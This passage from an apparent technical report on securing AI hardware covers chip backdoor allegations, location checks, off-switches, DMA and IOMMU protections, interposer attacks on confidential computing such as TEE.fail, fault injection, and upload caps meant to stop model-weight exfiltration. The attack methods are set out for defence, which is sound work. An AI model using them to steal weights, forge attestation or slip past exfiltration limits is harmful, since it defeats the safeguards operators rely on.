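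The denials were unusually direct. Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, called the story "100 percent a lie". According to statements that Supermicro (2021) later collected, the US director of national intelligence had seen no evidence of manipulation, and the NSA could not corroborate the report. Graham Cluley's *Supermicro says independent investigation found no spy chips on its motherboards* reports that Britain's GCHQ backed the denials by Apple and Amazon. An official may have seen no evidence even if someone else has. Cook's denial is harder to explain away because many Apple employees would have known if it was false.

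In December 2018, Supermicro (2018) told customers that an outside firm had tested a sample of its motherboards and found no malicious hardware. The sample included the type of board that Bloomberg had pictured and boards bought by companies named in the article. *Super Micro says review found no malicious chips in motherboards* (Menn, 2018) identified the firm as Nardello & Co. Supermicro commissioned the review. It did not tell customers how many boards the firm tested, so they could not judge how likely the sample was to include an altered board.

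Nobody has produced an altered board in the years since then, which is stronger evidence than the review. If each of 30 affected companies had a 10% chance of letting an altered board reach an independent researcher, the chance that none did would be 0.9³⁰, or about 4%. This assumes that the companies acted independently, and a government that collected all the boards could have kept them hidden. Still, the more companies an alleged attack affected, the more surprising it is that no sample has appeared.

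Bloomberg returned to the subject in February 2021. Robertson and Riley (2021), in *The Long Hack*, described three incidents that need separate assessment:

- In 2010, the US Department of Defense found thousands of servers sending data about military networks to China because of code hidden in the chips that handled start-up.
- In 2014, Intel found that hackers had entered its network through a server that downloaded malware from a supplier's update site.
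- In 2015, the FBI warned several companies about an extra chip containing backdoor code in one manufacturer's servers.

Only the FBI incident resembles the 2018 story. The Intel incident was an attack through a software download, which requires neither a hidden chip nor a dishonest employee at Supermicro. It is also the one that Supermicro partly acknowledged, saying that an Intel employee had once raised a question it could not verify, but that it had taken precautions anyway and had since replaced the update site with a more secure one. Supermicro called the article as a whole inaccurate, and the NSA said it could not confirm one of the incidents. Hackett (2021), in *Bloomberg's 'big hack' sequel only raises more questions*, was also unconvinced.

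The 2018 claim therefore remains unproven, and it now looks unlikely that an operation on that scale could have stayed secret. Altered firmware is a more realistic worry, since Binarly later showed that it could pass the signature check on Supermicro BMCs without an added chip. Owners of these servers have good reason to check the BMC's flash, though little reason to discard the boards.

### China's claim about the H20

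The H20 is a GPU that NVIDIA designed for sale in China within American export limits. On 31 July 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned the company over concerns that someone could track these chips and turn them off remotely. It demanded that NVIDIA explain "backdoor safety risks" and provide supporting documents (Fortune, 2025).

The regulator gave two reasons, according to the translations in heise's *"Sophisticated" backdoors* and Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks*. American lawmakers had called for tracking features in exported chips, and unnamed American AI experts had said that NVIDIA's technology for tracking and remote shutdown was "mature". The second reason implies that NVIDIA could build this technology into a chip, not that it had built it into the H20. The translated passages mention no test of an H20.

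NVIDIA denied that its chips contain anything that would give someone remote access or control. Its *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* also argues that they never should, because a built-in switch would be a permanent flaw that hackers could exploit. Outsiders can't fully check this denial either, because the GPU's design and much of its firmware are secret.

Later technical evidence supports the claim that tracking is feasible, but it is not evidence of a hidden function in the H20. Dorsey (2026), in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, mentions a demonstration of location checks on H100s, which are from the same generation as the H20. In November 2026, Representative Bill Foster said NVIDIA's staff had privately agreed that they could implement such tracking, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's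 Doubts* (2026).

A shutdown command would also have to reach the GPU, which connects to the internet only through other parts of the server. An operator that isolates its cluster would block an ordinary command, but a timer or a secret trigger in the data could still work. A Chinese laboratory could make the claim that the chips can be shut down much stronger by publishing the firmware code that would carry it out, or a repeatable test in which a message stops an H20. NVIDIA could strengthen its denial by letting outside reviewers read the firmware.

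### The Chip Security Act

The American proposal that the Chinese regulator mentioned is now close to becoming law. Senator Tom Cotton and Representative Bill Huizenga introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and a House committee approved it 42–0 in March 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act*. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports that on 3 December 2026 the last lawmaker whose approval it needed agreed to include it in the annual defence bill. Congress had not yet passed that bill, but it has passed one every year for decades.

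Eastland's sources said the final negotiations changed little, so Huizenga's (2026) *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* is probably a good guide to the final text. It gives the Commerce Department a year to require a way of detecting whether exported data-centre AI chips have gone to forbidden destinations. The department could accept regular inspections, declarations by a trusted American company that controls the chips, or location checks based on signals. The requirements would not apply to chips in the United States.

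Supporters point to the scale of smuggling. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* cites an estimate that smugglers took 140,000 chips to China in 2024. FDD Action (2026) cites a Financial Times report of more than $1 billion worth of smuggled chips in three months of 2025 and argues that the enforcement agency can't keep up. The Fund adds that the government could allow more exports to friendly countries if it could check where the chips went.

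The Center for Cybersecurity Policy argued against the 2025 versions, mainly because American and allied governments would use the same chips, so an attacker who broke the mechanism could locate their most sensitive systems or even disable them. It also warned that foreign buyers might turn to Chinese suppliers. The Fund replied that software can check a chip's location without changing the hardware, reading the customer's data or affecting calculations.

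The June text addresses part of the objection. It does not direct the department to require kill switches, hardware changes for location checks, or anything that would meaningfully weaken a chip's security. But the Fund goes too far in calling this a ban on kill switches. The clause only limits what the Act orders the department to do and leaves the department's other enforcement powers in place.

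Other critics find the bill too weak. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, notes that an operator could move chips before a scheduled inspection, so inspectors should arrive at random or at short notice. Rehman also calculates that stronger mechanisms might not be required until about four years after the Act takes effect.

### Checking location by signal delay

In a location check based on delay, a trusted server sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it and sends it back. No signal can travel faster than light, which covers about 300 km per millisecond, so a round trip of *t* milliseconds means the chip is at most 150 × *t* km away. If a server in Singapore gets a reply after 4 milliseconds, the chip is within 600 km. A chip in Shanghai, about 3,800 km away, would need at least 25 milliseconds to reply.

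A smuggler can delay the reply, but this only makes the chip look farther away. Network congestion has the same effect, so the method is more likely to cause false alarms than to miss a distant chip. The Fund expects an accuracy of about 50 miles, while Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate of 20 miles at best. Either would be enough to tell Singapore from Shanghai, but not to distinguish neighbouring data centres.

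The check fails if the smuggler extracts the chip's signing key, because a small computer left in Singapore could then respond in the chip's place. The check also can't show who is using the chip. A Chinese company could rent GPUs in Singapore without moving any hardware.

NVIDIA has started requiring location reports without waiting for Congress. On 30 November 2026, it announced that "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out GPUs) outside the United States must install its Fleet Intelligence software. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that NVIDIA has not announced any penalties for refusing, and that the software already covers more than 100,000 GPUs. Those GPUs are a small share of the millions NVIDIA has shipped.

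According to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026), an open-source program on each server reads data about the GPUs and sends it to a cloud service that NVIDIA runs. It supports attestation on Blackwell and Vera Rubin GPUs but not on older Hopper GPUs, so reports from H100s, which are Hopper GPUs, should be easier to fake. NVIDIA has not explained exactly how it will verify locations.

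The program gives operators one more thing to audit. Staff can read its source, build it themselves and limit which servers it may contact. They can't inspect NVIDIA's cloud service in the same way. A thief who copied the service's records might learn where many of the world's AI clusters are.

### Off-switches inside the chip

An off-switch goes much further than a location check. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposes building thousands of small "security blocks" into each accelerator. Every block controls a simple but essential function, such as addition or the routing of data, and works like this:

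1. When the chip starts, the block has no permission to operate. It generates a random number, which the chip's owner sends to an authoriser, such as a regulator.
2. The authoriser signs a licence for that number.
3. The block checks the signature with a public key built into its circuits and adds a fixed amount to its usage allowance.
4. Each operation uses up some of the allowance. At zero, the block stops the function it controls.

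The chip stops when licences stop arriving. An "off" command would not work on stolen chips if the thief disconnected them from the internet. The random number prevents the thief from reusing an old licence.

Petrie estimates that each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would take up about 0.5% of an H100. To unlock the chip, an attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the circuits beside them, and repeat the work on every chip. The design is meant to withstand a secret billion-dollar project to unlock at least 10,000 chips. This is a sensible way to make physical attacks expensive, but it is still only on paper and needs testing on real chips.

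The case for requiring chips to have a current licence is that governments could stop the use of stolen chips, or quickly halt dangerous AI development if the risks suddenly grew. But the authoriser's keys would become an extremely valuable target. A thief who copied the keys could license any number of chips, and an attacker who destroyed every copy would permanently disable all the chips that depend on them. Cutting off communication with the authoriser would also stop the chips once their licences ran out.

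Petrie suggests keeping backup keys in several places, requiring several parties to approve each licence, and making licences last for days. Using different keys for different batches of chips would limit the damage from a stolen key. However, the main design builds the public key permanently into the circuits. Each new key would therefore need at least one changed mask, and the owner of a chip already in use could not replace its key after a theft.

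None of this would reassure a buyer who distrusts the authoriser. A Chinese operator would see it as the kind of shutdown function that its government alleged was in the H20, even if several American agencies shared control. An international group of authorisers might be more acceptable if no single country could block a licence, but that condition would also make it harder to stop the chips of a country with allies in the group.

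### Whether disclosure makes a control safer

An operator that knows about a control can isolate it, watch its traffic, ask who holds the keys, or refuse to buy the product. Outside researchers can look for flaws, and the vendor can fix them openly. With a secret backdoor, none of this is possible until someone finds it.

A disclosed control can still be easy to attack. Every BMC openly lets its owner switch off a server remotely, and attackers value BMCs for that same ability. A compulsory control would also be identical in every chip of a given model, so one flaw could affect them all, and attackers would learn where to look from public documents.

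Disclosure also helps less if nobody can check the details. The US government announced the Clipper chip's backdoor in 1993 but kept the chip's algorithm secret. An AT&T researcher found a serious flaw the next year, and according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy, only one commercial phone ever used the chip.

The owner's consent matters too. NVIDIA wrote that "optional software features, controlled by the user, are not hardware backdoors". The Fund quotes this to defend location checks but omits the word "optional". Fleet Intelligence is no longer optional for foreign neoclouds, so they can't remove the risk by switching it off. It is still not a backdoor, because its existence is public.

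A disclosed control is safer than a secret one with the same powers, but what a control can do matters more than whether it is disclosed. An attacker who takes over a tool that can only report locations learns where the chips are. If the chips have an off-switch and need licences to keep running, an attacker who blocks those licences can stop a whole data centre. Before accepting either kind of control, a buyer should ask for a complete list of remote functions, have an outside reviewer confirm it against the firmware, and test what the hardware does when it loses contact with the vendor.

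## Limiting what a compromised network card can do

Operators sometimes have to use network cards whose firmware no outsider has reviewed, and even a card that passed every check can have an undiscovered flaw. Operators can therefore limit what the card can reach, starting with direct memory access (DMA), because an attacker who exploits a flaw in the card can use DMA to take control of the whole server.

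A hostile card with unrestricted DMA can read passwords, encryption keys and model weights from the host's memory. It can also overwrite the operating system's code in memory and take control of the host, even if the host's software has no flaws. Drives have similar access. Eclypsium (2021), a hardware security firm, warned that a drive with compromised firmware could let an attacker run code before the operating system and most security software start.

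### How the IOMMU restricts a device

The input-output memory management unit (IOMMU) is a circuit in the host processor that checks each device's memory requests against a table. Receiving a packet works like this:

1. The card's driver chooses a page of memory, usually 4,096 bytes, and adds a table entry that lets the card write to it.
2. The card sends a write request. The IOMMU finds the entry, translates the card's address into the page's real address and lets the write through.
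3. The driver removes the entry once the packet has arrived.

If the card requests an address that has no entry in the IOMMU's table, the IOMMU blocks the request. Each device can have its own table, which also isolates devices from one another, as Red Hat explains.

Markettos, Rothwell and colleagues showed in *Thunderclap* (2019) how much this protection depends on the operating system. They built a device that imitated a network card and connected it to computers running macOS, FreeBSD, Linux and Windows. Windows used the IOMMU only in limited cases, and many versions of Linux left it off. Even with the IOMMU on, the fake card took control of macOS and FreeBSD, because both kept their own sensitive data in pages the card could write to. On macOS, devices also shared one IOMMU table, so the card could read keystrokes from a USB keyboard. On Linux, the card could bypass the IOMMU by marking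 its requests as already translated.

Developers have since fixed several of these flaws, but the card still gets access to memory in whole pages. A 1,500-byte packet leaves about 2,600 bytes of its page free, and the card can access whatever else the operating system puts there. A driver can avoid this by reserving separate pages for packets and copying the data in and out, though this is somewhat slower.

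### Settings that weaken the IOMMU

An operator can't assume that the IOMMU is on. Schneier (2026), in *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips*, reports that it is off by default in BIOS settings. AMD's *Input-Output Memory Management Unit (IOMMU)* describes it as on by default in Linux. Both can be true because Linux can use the IOMMU only if the boot firmware makes it available. Secure Blink describes a firmware flaw that left the IOMMU inactive early in start-up, when any PCIe device could reach all of the memory.

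Even an active IOMMU may not restrict a device's access to memory. In pass-through mode, devices that belong to the host use physical memory addresses and can reach all of the host's memory. Operators often choose this mode for speed or because other features require it.

One such feature is GPUDirect RDMA, which lets a network card exchange data directly with a GPU. Large training runs use it because copying the data through the host's memory would be slow. NVIDIA's *Developing a Linux Kernel Module using GPUDirect RDMA* tells operators to turn the IOMMU off or set it to pass-through, because the feature requires every device to use the same addresses.

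Direct transfers are fastest when only PCIe switches connect the card and the GPU. The data can then bypass the host processor, so the IOMMU may never check it. PCIe switches have access-control settings that can send this traffic through the processor for checking, but direct transfers on NVIDIA's Grace Blackwell systems work correctly only with particular settings, according to the company's *GPUDirect RDMA Testing*. A compromised card could use the direct route to reach any GPU memory the driver has opened to other devices, unless GPU confidential computing blocks it.

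| IOMMU setting | Host memory the card can reach | Why operators choose it |
|---|---|---|
| Off | All of it | Speed, or an unchanged default |
| Pass-through | All of it | Direct transfers to GPUs, monitoring from a DPU |
| Translation with delayed removal | Its assigned pages, plus old ones for some milliseconds | Removing entries in batches is faster |
| Translation with immediate removal | Its assigned pages | Strongest restriction |

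Staff should check which mode the operating system is using, since it can use pass-through even when the BIOS setting is "enabled". The strongest setting suits a server running a model that fits on that one server, because its GPUs rarely need to exchange data with other servers. A training cluster will probably need weaker restrictions, which is a good reason to spend more of the audit budget on its network cards.

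### Eclypsium's demonstration on an NVIDIA platform

In October 2026, Eclypsium demonstrated an attack that changed a model's answers from outside the host. The researchers altered the model's weights on an NVIDIA computing platform, according to a CNN report carried by Scripps News. In one test, the model then assigned a much higher probability to a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. In another, a model on the tampered hardware told a user with chest pain to stay at home instead of going to hospital. The attack took less than a minute, and the user would not have noticed it.

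The attacker generally needs to be on a network that can reach the server's DPU or BMC, and certain security settings have to be off. CNN did not name the settings, but the IOMMU is very likely one of them. NVIDIA replied that strong memory access protections can block the attack, and Joe FitzPatrick, a hardware security instructor who reviewed the findings for CNN, considered the attacks fundamentally the same as other DMA attacks.

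NVIDIA also said that it had found nothing new to the industry in the "hypothetical scenarios". That is fair as to the technique, which is older than *Thunderclap*, but it is less reassuring to operators who followed NVIDIA's instructions for direct GPU transfers, which call for pass-through.

Eclypsium researchers Lyakhov and Michael described a similar route in their CanSecWest 2026 talk, *Bootkit-in-front-of-a-bootkit*. They bypassed secure boot on NVIDIA's BlueField-3 DPU and installed what they call the first known DPU bootkit, malicious code that runs before the DPU's operating system. They then used the DPU to launch a DMA attack on the host. Reinstalling the host's software would not remove such a bootkit.

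Eclypsium sells a platform that checks AI servers for vulnerable or altered components, so it gains customers when operators worry about these attacks. It has also joined NVIDIA's start-up programme (Eclypsium, 2025). But FitzPatrick and a second outside expert found the results credible, and the attack relies on a well-understood weakness.

Firmware attestation would not reveal the altered weights. An operator could periodically rehash the weights in memory, but an attacker who controls the host could also alter the hashing program. Preventing access to that memory is much more reliable.

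### Link encryption and device authentication

Two PCIe standards help protect the connection between a device and the processor. One of them, Integrity and Data Encryption (IDE), encrypts the traffic and detects changes to it. With the right configuration, data stays encrypted through any switches on the way, so a compromised switch can't read it. IDE covers only the PCIe link, so it doesn't protect against an interposer (a small added circuit) on the server's memory bus.

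The TEE Device Interface Security Protocol (TDISP) lets a confidential virtual machine decide whether to trust a device. The virtual machine checks the device's identity and firmware through attestation, and the device locks its configuration so the host cannot change it. If the virtual machine accepts the device, the processor lets the device access the virtual machine's private memory through DMA.

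Neither IDE nor TDISP limits what a card can do if its malicious firmware carries a valid signature. IDE would protect the data only on its way to the card, which would then decrypt it. TDISP could make matters worse, because a virtual machine that accepts the card gives it access to private memory that the processor would otherwise block. If nobody can check a card properly, the virtual machine should not accept it. The virtual machine can instead encrypt its data, copy the encrypted data to shared memory and let the card read only that copy.

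### Encrypting data before it reaches the card

A card can read any unencrypted data that passes through it, even with a perfect IOMMU. The sender should therefore encrypt and authenticate the data before it reaches the card, so that the card can't read it and the receiver can detect any change. The card could still drop or delay packets and observe their sizes.

Keeping keys and unencrypted data away from a DPU conflicts with one of the main reasons to buy one. As Lyakhov and Michael note, DPUs take over encryption from the host, and a DPU that does this handles both. An operator that distrusts the DPU should leave encryption offload off.

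The host may not be able to encrypt traffic fast enough, though. If one processor core encrypts 5 gigabytes a second, a card running at 800 gigabits a second needs 20 cores, and eight cards need 160. Host encryption is feasible for storage traffic and occasional transfers but hardly for a training run, where the accelerators would have to encrypt the data themselves. The draft SL5 standard already requires accelerators to encrypt traffic on the links between them.

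### Security monitoring on the DPU

NVIDIA's Argus software inspects the host's memory from the DPU to list the running programs and compare their hashes with the expected ones. NVIDIA argues that, unlike security software on the host, Argus uses none of the host's processing time and keeps working after an attacker takes over the operating system. Both advantages are useful, especially to a cloud provider whose customers control the host.

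But the monitor needs the access that an IOMMU is meant to restrict. For servers without virtual machines, NVIDIA's *DOCA Argus Service* gives operators two options: turn the IOMMU off or use pass-through. Both settings affect the whole host, so they can also remove the restrictions on the network cards and drives. Argus only needs to read memory, but these settings let the DPU write to it too.

Argus also identifies the host's version of Linux and uses a map for that version to find structures in memory. Malicious code on the DPU could use the same method to find structures to change. The DPU is also connected to the network, so one compromised device could receive commands, alter the host and send out the data it found.

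The monitor is probably worth the risk if the operator mainly fears that customers or hackers will take over the host. An operator that fears a compromised supplier, which is part of SL5's threat model, should keep the IOMMU strict and monitor the server in other ways. NVIDIA could make the choice easier by supporting a mode in which the IOMMU gives the DPU read-only access to the few pages that Argus needs.

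### DPU privileges and the management network

NVIDIA's *RDG for DPF Zero Trust (DPF-ZT) with HBN and Argus DPU Services* (2026) describes a "zero-trust" mode in which the DPU appears to the host as a standard network card and the host cannot access its management functions. This protects the DPU from a compromised host, but the host still needs a strict IOMMU to protect it from a compromised DPU. Operators that don't use the DPU's own computer can reduce the amount of software they have to secure by switching the device to a simpler network-card mode or buying an ordinary card.

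In zero-trust mode, administrators manage the DPU through a separate network, behind a firewall in NVIDIA's example. That would have made Eclypsium's attack harder, since the attacker needed a network route to the DPU or BMC. Monitoring tools should be isolated in the same way. Cybernews' *Nvidia monitoring bug could have knocked AI offline* reports that researchers found more than 2,000 GPU servers with an NVIDIA monitoring tool open to the internet without a login, and that on hundreds of them the tool had a flaw that let outsiders crash it.

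NVIDIA's guide requires the same administrator password on the BMC of every DPU that its software manages, so an attacker who stole that password could log in to any of them from within the separate network. An operator following the guide should divide its DPUs into groups with separate passwords and management systems, and prevent the BMCs from connecting to one another. Staff should also log traffic on the separate network, because NVIDIA warns that BMCs often run outside normal security monitoring.

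### Two encryptors between sites

Thiergart and colleagues follow a US National Security Agency rule in requiring two encryption devices at each end of a connection between sites. If an attacker has a 5% chance of being able to break each device, and the chances are independent, the chance of breaking both is 0.25%.

That figure assumes that the weaknesses are independent. Two suppliers may use the same chip or encryption library, so the buyer should compare their bills of materials. Different administrators should hold the keys for each device, because a single insider with both sets of keys could defeat both layers.

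The second layer also makes the link less dependable. With four encryptors on the link, each out of service 0.1% of the time, the link would be down for about 35 hours a year. The encryptors protect only the connection between sites, so a compromised card inside either building can still read any unencrypted data that reaches it. Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether even several encryptors can secure a long-distance link against a leading state.

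### Capping the data that can leave

All these defences might fail together, so the SL5 draft adds a limit that works even if an attacker controls every server. The systems that hold the weights sit in an isolated "weight enclave", and hardware at its boundary caps how fast data can leave. Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* had earlier argued for such a cap because weights are far larger than most secrets and an upload limit is relatively simple to enforce. According to MIRI's *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, Anthropic includes limits of this kind in the security measures for its ASL-3 safety level.

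The draft sets no figure, but 10 kilobytes a second shows the effect. One terabyte is 10¹² bytes, so it would take 10⁸ seconds, or about three years, to leave:

| What leaves | Size | Time at 10 kilobytes a second |
|---|---|---|
| Encryption key | 32 bytes | 0.003 seconds |
| Description of a new training method | 20 kilobytes | 2 seconds |
| Collection of source code | 1 gigabyte | 28 hours |
| Weights compressed to a quarter of their size | 250 gigabytes | 9.5 months |
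| Full weights | 1 terabyte | 3.2 years |

An attacker might accept a slightly worse copy of the model, so the operator should base the cap on the model's compressed size. The cap should also apply to all sites combined. If ten enclaves hold the same model and each has its own cap, an attacker inside all of them could take a different tenth of the weights from each and have the full set in under four months.

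The cap is also hard to combine with a popular public service. Suppose 10,000 people use a model at once and each receives 50 tokens (short pieces of text) a second, at four bytes per token. The answers alone need 2 megabytes a second, and at that rate a terabyte could leave in six days. The draft is meant for internal research, where an operator can send out only results and keep the model's lengthy reasoning inside. Larger transfers have to travel on encrypted drives, which also need to be guarded.

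A network card must not enforce the cap on its own data rate, because a compromised card could ignore it. A separate, simple device from another supplier should enforce the cap, and staff should test that device by trying to send data faster than it allows.

The top rows of the table show why a cap does little to protect small secrets, such as keys and research ideas. A cap also doesn't limit signals that bypass the network, though MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* considers tolerating a few kilobits a second of them. At 5 kilobits a second, leaking a terabyte would take about 50 years.

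An attacker could sabotage a model without sending any data out across the boundary, by altering its weights, as Eclypsium did, or by corrupting a training run. To defend against this, the operator has to rely on restricting DMA, authenticating data and checking the model's results on other hardware.

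## Protecting installed hardware against physical tampering

Limits on memory access and uploads can't stop someone who opens the server and attaches equipment to the wires between its chips. Confidential computing encrypts the data on some of those wires, but in autumn 2025 two research teams showed that cheap equipment could defeat this encryption.

### WireTap, Battering RAM and TEE.fail

Each of the three attacks places an interposer between a memory module and its slot on the motherboard. WireTap and TEE.fail come from Georgia Tech and Purdue University, and Battering RAM from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham. The table uses figures from the *TEE.fail* poster and Intel's account of WireTap and Battering RAM, plus a cost from KU Leuven and a time from SC Media's *Intel SGX defenses threatened by novel WireTap intrusion*. SGX is an older Intel TEE that protects a single program.

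| | WireTap | Battering RAM | TEE.fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory type | DDR4 | DDR4 | DDR5, the newer standard |
| Processors | Third-generation Intel Xeon | Third-generation Xeon, and AMD | Fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon, Xeon 6, and AMD Zen 5 |
| Equipment | Second-hand electronics | Under €50 | Under $1,000 |
| Method | Watches encrypted traffic | Redirects memory addresses | Watches encrypted traffic |
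| Result | SGX attestation key within 45 minutes | Reading and writing of SGX-protected memory | Attestation keys for SGX and TDX; signing keys from an AMD-protected virtual machine |

Earlier academic work estimated that monitoring memory traffic would cost about $170,000. The TEE.fail team monitored it with tweezers, simple soldering irons and old test equipment. Goodin (2025), in *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses*, reports that one version of the equipment fits in a 17-inch briefcase and the attack takes three minutes.

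The attacker must also control the host's operating system. The interposer monitors only one memory channel, and a server running TDX has at least 16, so the operating system has to put the data the attacker wants on that channel. Keeping the host's software secure therefore makes the attack much harder for an intruder. It doesn't help against a dishonest operator, who controls both the software and the building.

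The team attacked an Intel processor that Intel rated fully up to date and extracted the key that certifies its attestation keys. An attacker who has this key can remove the equipment and sign false attestation reports for any computer, even one without an Intel TEE.

The team used the stolen key to make unprotected GPU work look protected. They signed a false report that a virtual machine was running inside TDX. They could use a genuine NVIDIA report from a GPU in another computer, because the report doesn't identify the virtual machine using the GPU. Both reports passed the customer's checks, although the work ran without any TEE. The team demonstrated this with two applications, one of them a chat interface for a language model.

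Combining the two reports into one statement, as the PAL\*M system does, would not prevent this, because the attacker could sign the combined statement with the stolen key. In a safer design, the GPU would sign the key for the customer's connection, so that only that GPU could decrypt the data.

### How repeated ciphertexts reveal a key

TEE.fail exploits deterministic encryption. If the processor writes the same value to the same address twice, the encrypted version is the same both times.

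Suppose a program uses its secret key two bits at a time, and for each pair writes one of four values to a fixed place in memory. An attacker first watches the program process a known input and notes how each value looks when encrypted:

| Key bits | Encrypted value on the wires |
|---|---|
| 00 | 7F |
| 01 | C2 |
| 10 | 19 |
| 11 | A4 |

The program then uses its secret key, and the attacker sees C2, C2, 7F, A4. In the table, these values correspond to 01 01 00 11. The attacker has read eight bits of the secret key without breaking the cipher or learning the encryption key.

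Such a dictionary works only if the data can take few possible values, and a 16-byte block of model weights could take far too many. But an attacker with a stolen attestation key doesn't need to read weights from encrypted memory, because the weights' owner will send them to the attacker's false TEE.

If the processor mixed a fresh number into every write, the encrypted value would never repeat. Intel's first SGX processors did this, but they protected only a few hundred megabytes. Servers have to encrypt terabytes, and storing and checking the extra numbers would slow them down considerably.

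AMD's Zen 5 processors have a feature that prevents the host's software from reading encrypted memory and building a dictionary of the encrypted values. An interposer can still read the same encrypted data from the memory bus.

Programmers can protect small secrets themselves. The researchers suggest storing a changing 64-bit counter beside every 64 bits of sensitive data, so that no block repeats. This doubles the memory the data takes up, which hardly matters for a 32-byte key but would halve the amount of data a server could hold in memory if applied to everything.

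### The makers' exclusion of physical attacks

Intel considers these attacks outside the protection it offers, and it maintained that position in its announcement about *TEE.fail*. It recommends an integrity-checking mode on its newer processors against attacks that redirect addresses, such as Battering RAM, but that mode would not stop TEE.fail from reading memory traffic. Intel also told the researchers that microcode updates can't change the encryption circuits in current processors. AMD states in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it plans no mitigations.

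NVIDIA's position is less clear. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) lists protection against interposers on PCIe and DDR memory as a goal, and excludes only "sophisticated physical attacks". TEE.fail uses a DDR memory interposer that a hobbyist could build. NVIDIA relies on Intel and AMD to protect that memory, so it can't achieve this goal alone. NVIDIA told Goodin that physical controls reduce the risk to its GPUs.

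HD Moore, founder of the security company runZero, told Goodin that physical access is "the entire point" of a TEE. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) makes the same objection. Goodin also found more than a dozen organisations whose public assurances were confusing, misleading or false. NVIDIA had claimed protection against "anyone with physical access to the servers".

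The makers have a reasonable technical case for excluding physical attacks, since Intel says full protection would significantly raise the cost of a server. But they should state the exclusion wherever they advertise the product. An operator with its own data centre can add guards and locks, but a customer who rents a server may not know which building it is in.

Some services have since begun to check that a server belongs to a known cloud provider, or to accept only processors on an approved list. Secret Network, a blockchain service, stopped admitting new machines. An approved list blocks keys stolen from unlisted machines, but not from listed ones. A government could also order a cloud provider to carry out the attack.

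SecurityWeek reports that software and firmware updates can't fix Battering RAM, so makers can't repair the hardware already in use. Battering RAM also defeated the firmware defences that Intel and AMD introduced after BadRAM, a 2024 attack. The announcement of TU Graz's May 2026 talk *Past the Perimeter* still describes memory encryption as reliably bypassable with about $50 of custom hardware. Operators will have to keep attackers away from the memory slots for the life of these servers.

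### Switches, meshes and sensors

Tamper evidence shows that somebody opened a device, tamper resistance makes opening it difficult, and tamper response reacts to the opening, usually by erasing keys. A numbered seal provides only evidence. That may be enough for a card in storage, but on a running server, staff might not find the broken seal until days after a thief has taken the data.

The simplest sensor is a switch that opens when someone lifts the cover. An attacker can avoid it by drilling through another side, so stronger enclosures have a conductive mesh in every wall. The mesh is a long, thin wire folded back and forth. A circuit continuously measures the wire's resistance or capacitance, which changes if a drill cuts it. The gaps between the folds must be narrower than the thinnest probe the designer wants to stop.

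*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) surveys such enclosures as part of a proposal for accelerators that can prove how their owners use them. One method sends radio waves through the inside of the enclosure and checks whether the pattern of reflections has changed. Its developers had tested a prototype only with metal probes, so the method might miss plastic or glass ones.

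The enclosure can also generate the key. A physically unclonable function (PUF) turns small, random differences in a material into a number. If the material is the mesh in the walls, drilling changes the measurements and the device can no longer derive its key. This needs no battery, and there is no stored key to steal while the power is off. But deriving the key may take seconds, which is too slow to catch a quick attack, and the device then holds the key in ordinary circuits, which an attacker might probe. Designers therefore also need active sensors, which can react in about a millisecond.

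Other sensors detect abnormal voltage, laser light, radiation and temperature. Unusual cold can be a sign of tampering because chilled memory chips keep their contents longer without power. A battery has to keep the sensors running when the server is unplugged.

Erasing a 32-byte key takes almost no time and makes everything encrypted with it unreadable. An accelerator is harder to protect because its memory holds unencrypted weights. Overwriting the 80 GB in an H100 at the full speed of about 3 terabytes a second would take about 27 milliseconds, if the chip still had power and worked normally. When an H100 resets, it blocks access to its memory until the firmware has cleared it, according to *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100* (Nertney, 2023). This protects against restarting the GPU to read leftover data, but not against probing the memory while the GPU is running.

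Erasing data is not enough to enforce rules on how an owner may use a chip, because the owner could remove the monitoring and keep computing. Petrie and Aarne therefore discuss destroying the accelerator. Charged capacitors could burn out critical circuits with a surge of voltage, and makers could add the capacitors to existing designs. Antifuses, tiny connections that a high voltage closes permanently, could disable the chip in thousands of places, but the designer has to include them before manufacture. A more experimental idea is to ignite a reactive material on the chip's surface. An operator that only wants to protect its model weights has little reason to accept the risk of any of these methods.

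### Fault injection

Attackers can inject faults without opening the chip. For example, a brief drop in voltage at the right moment can make the chip skip an instruction. If the chip skips the jump to the error routine after a failed signature check, it starts unsigned firmware.

Programmers can make this harder by repeating the check, as in this invented example:

```c
if (check_signature(image) != 0x5AA3C369) halt();
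wait_random_time();
if (check_signature(image) != 0x5AA3C369) halt();
start(image);
```

The attacker now has to cause two faults, and the random wait makes the second hard to time. The long number also helps, because if the function returned 1 for a valid signature and 0 for an invalid one, a fault that changed one bit could turn an invalid result into a valid one. A compiler may delete the second check because it looks redundant, so auditors should confirm that the finished binary contains both.

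If an attacker must skip two checks, and each fault independently has a 1% chance of skipping one, the chance of skipping both is 0.01%, or one in 10,000. An attacker who can restart the device every ten seconds would need about 28 hours on average to succeed. The device should therefore count failed starts and erase its keys or lock itself after a few. Voltage sensors and a second circuit that repeats the calculation in parallel also help.

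### The four levels of FIPS 140-3

FIPS 140-3 is the US government's standard for cryptographic modules, the devices or components that store keys and encrypt data. It has four levels of physical security for hardware, and each includes the requirements of the levels below it.

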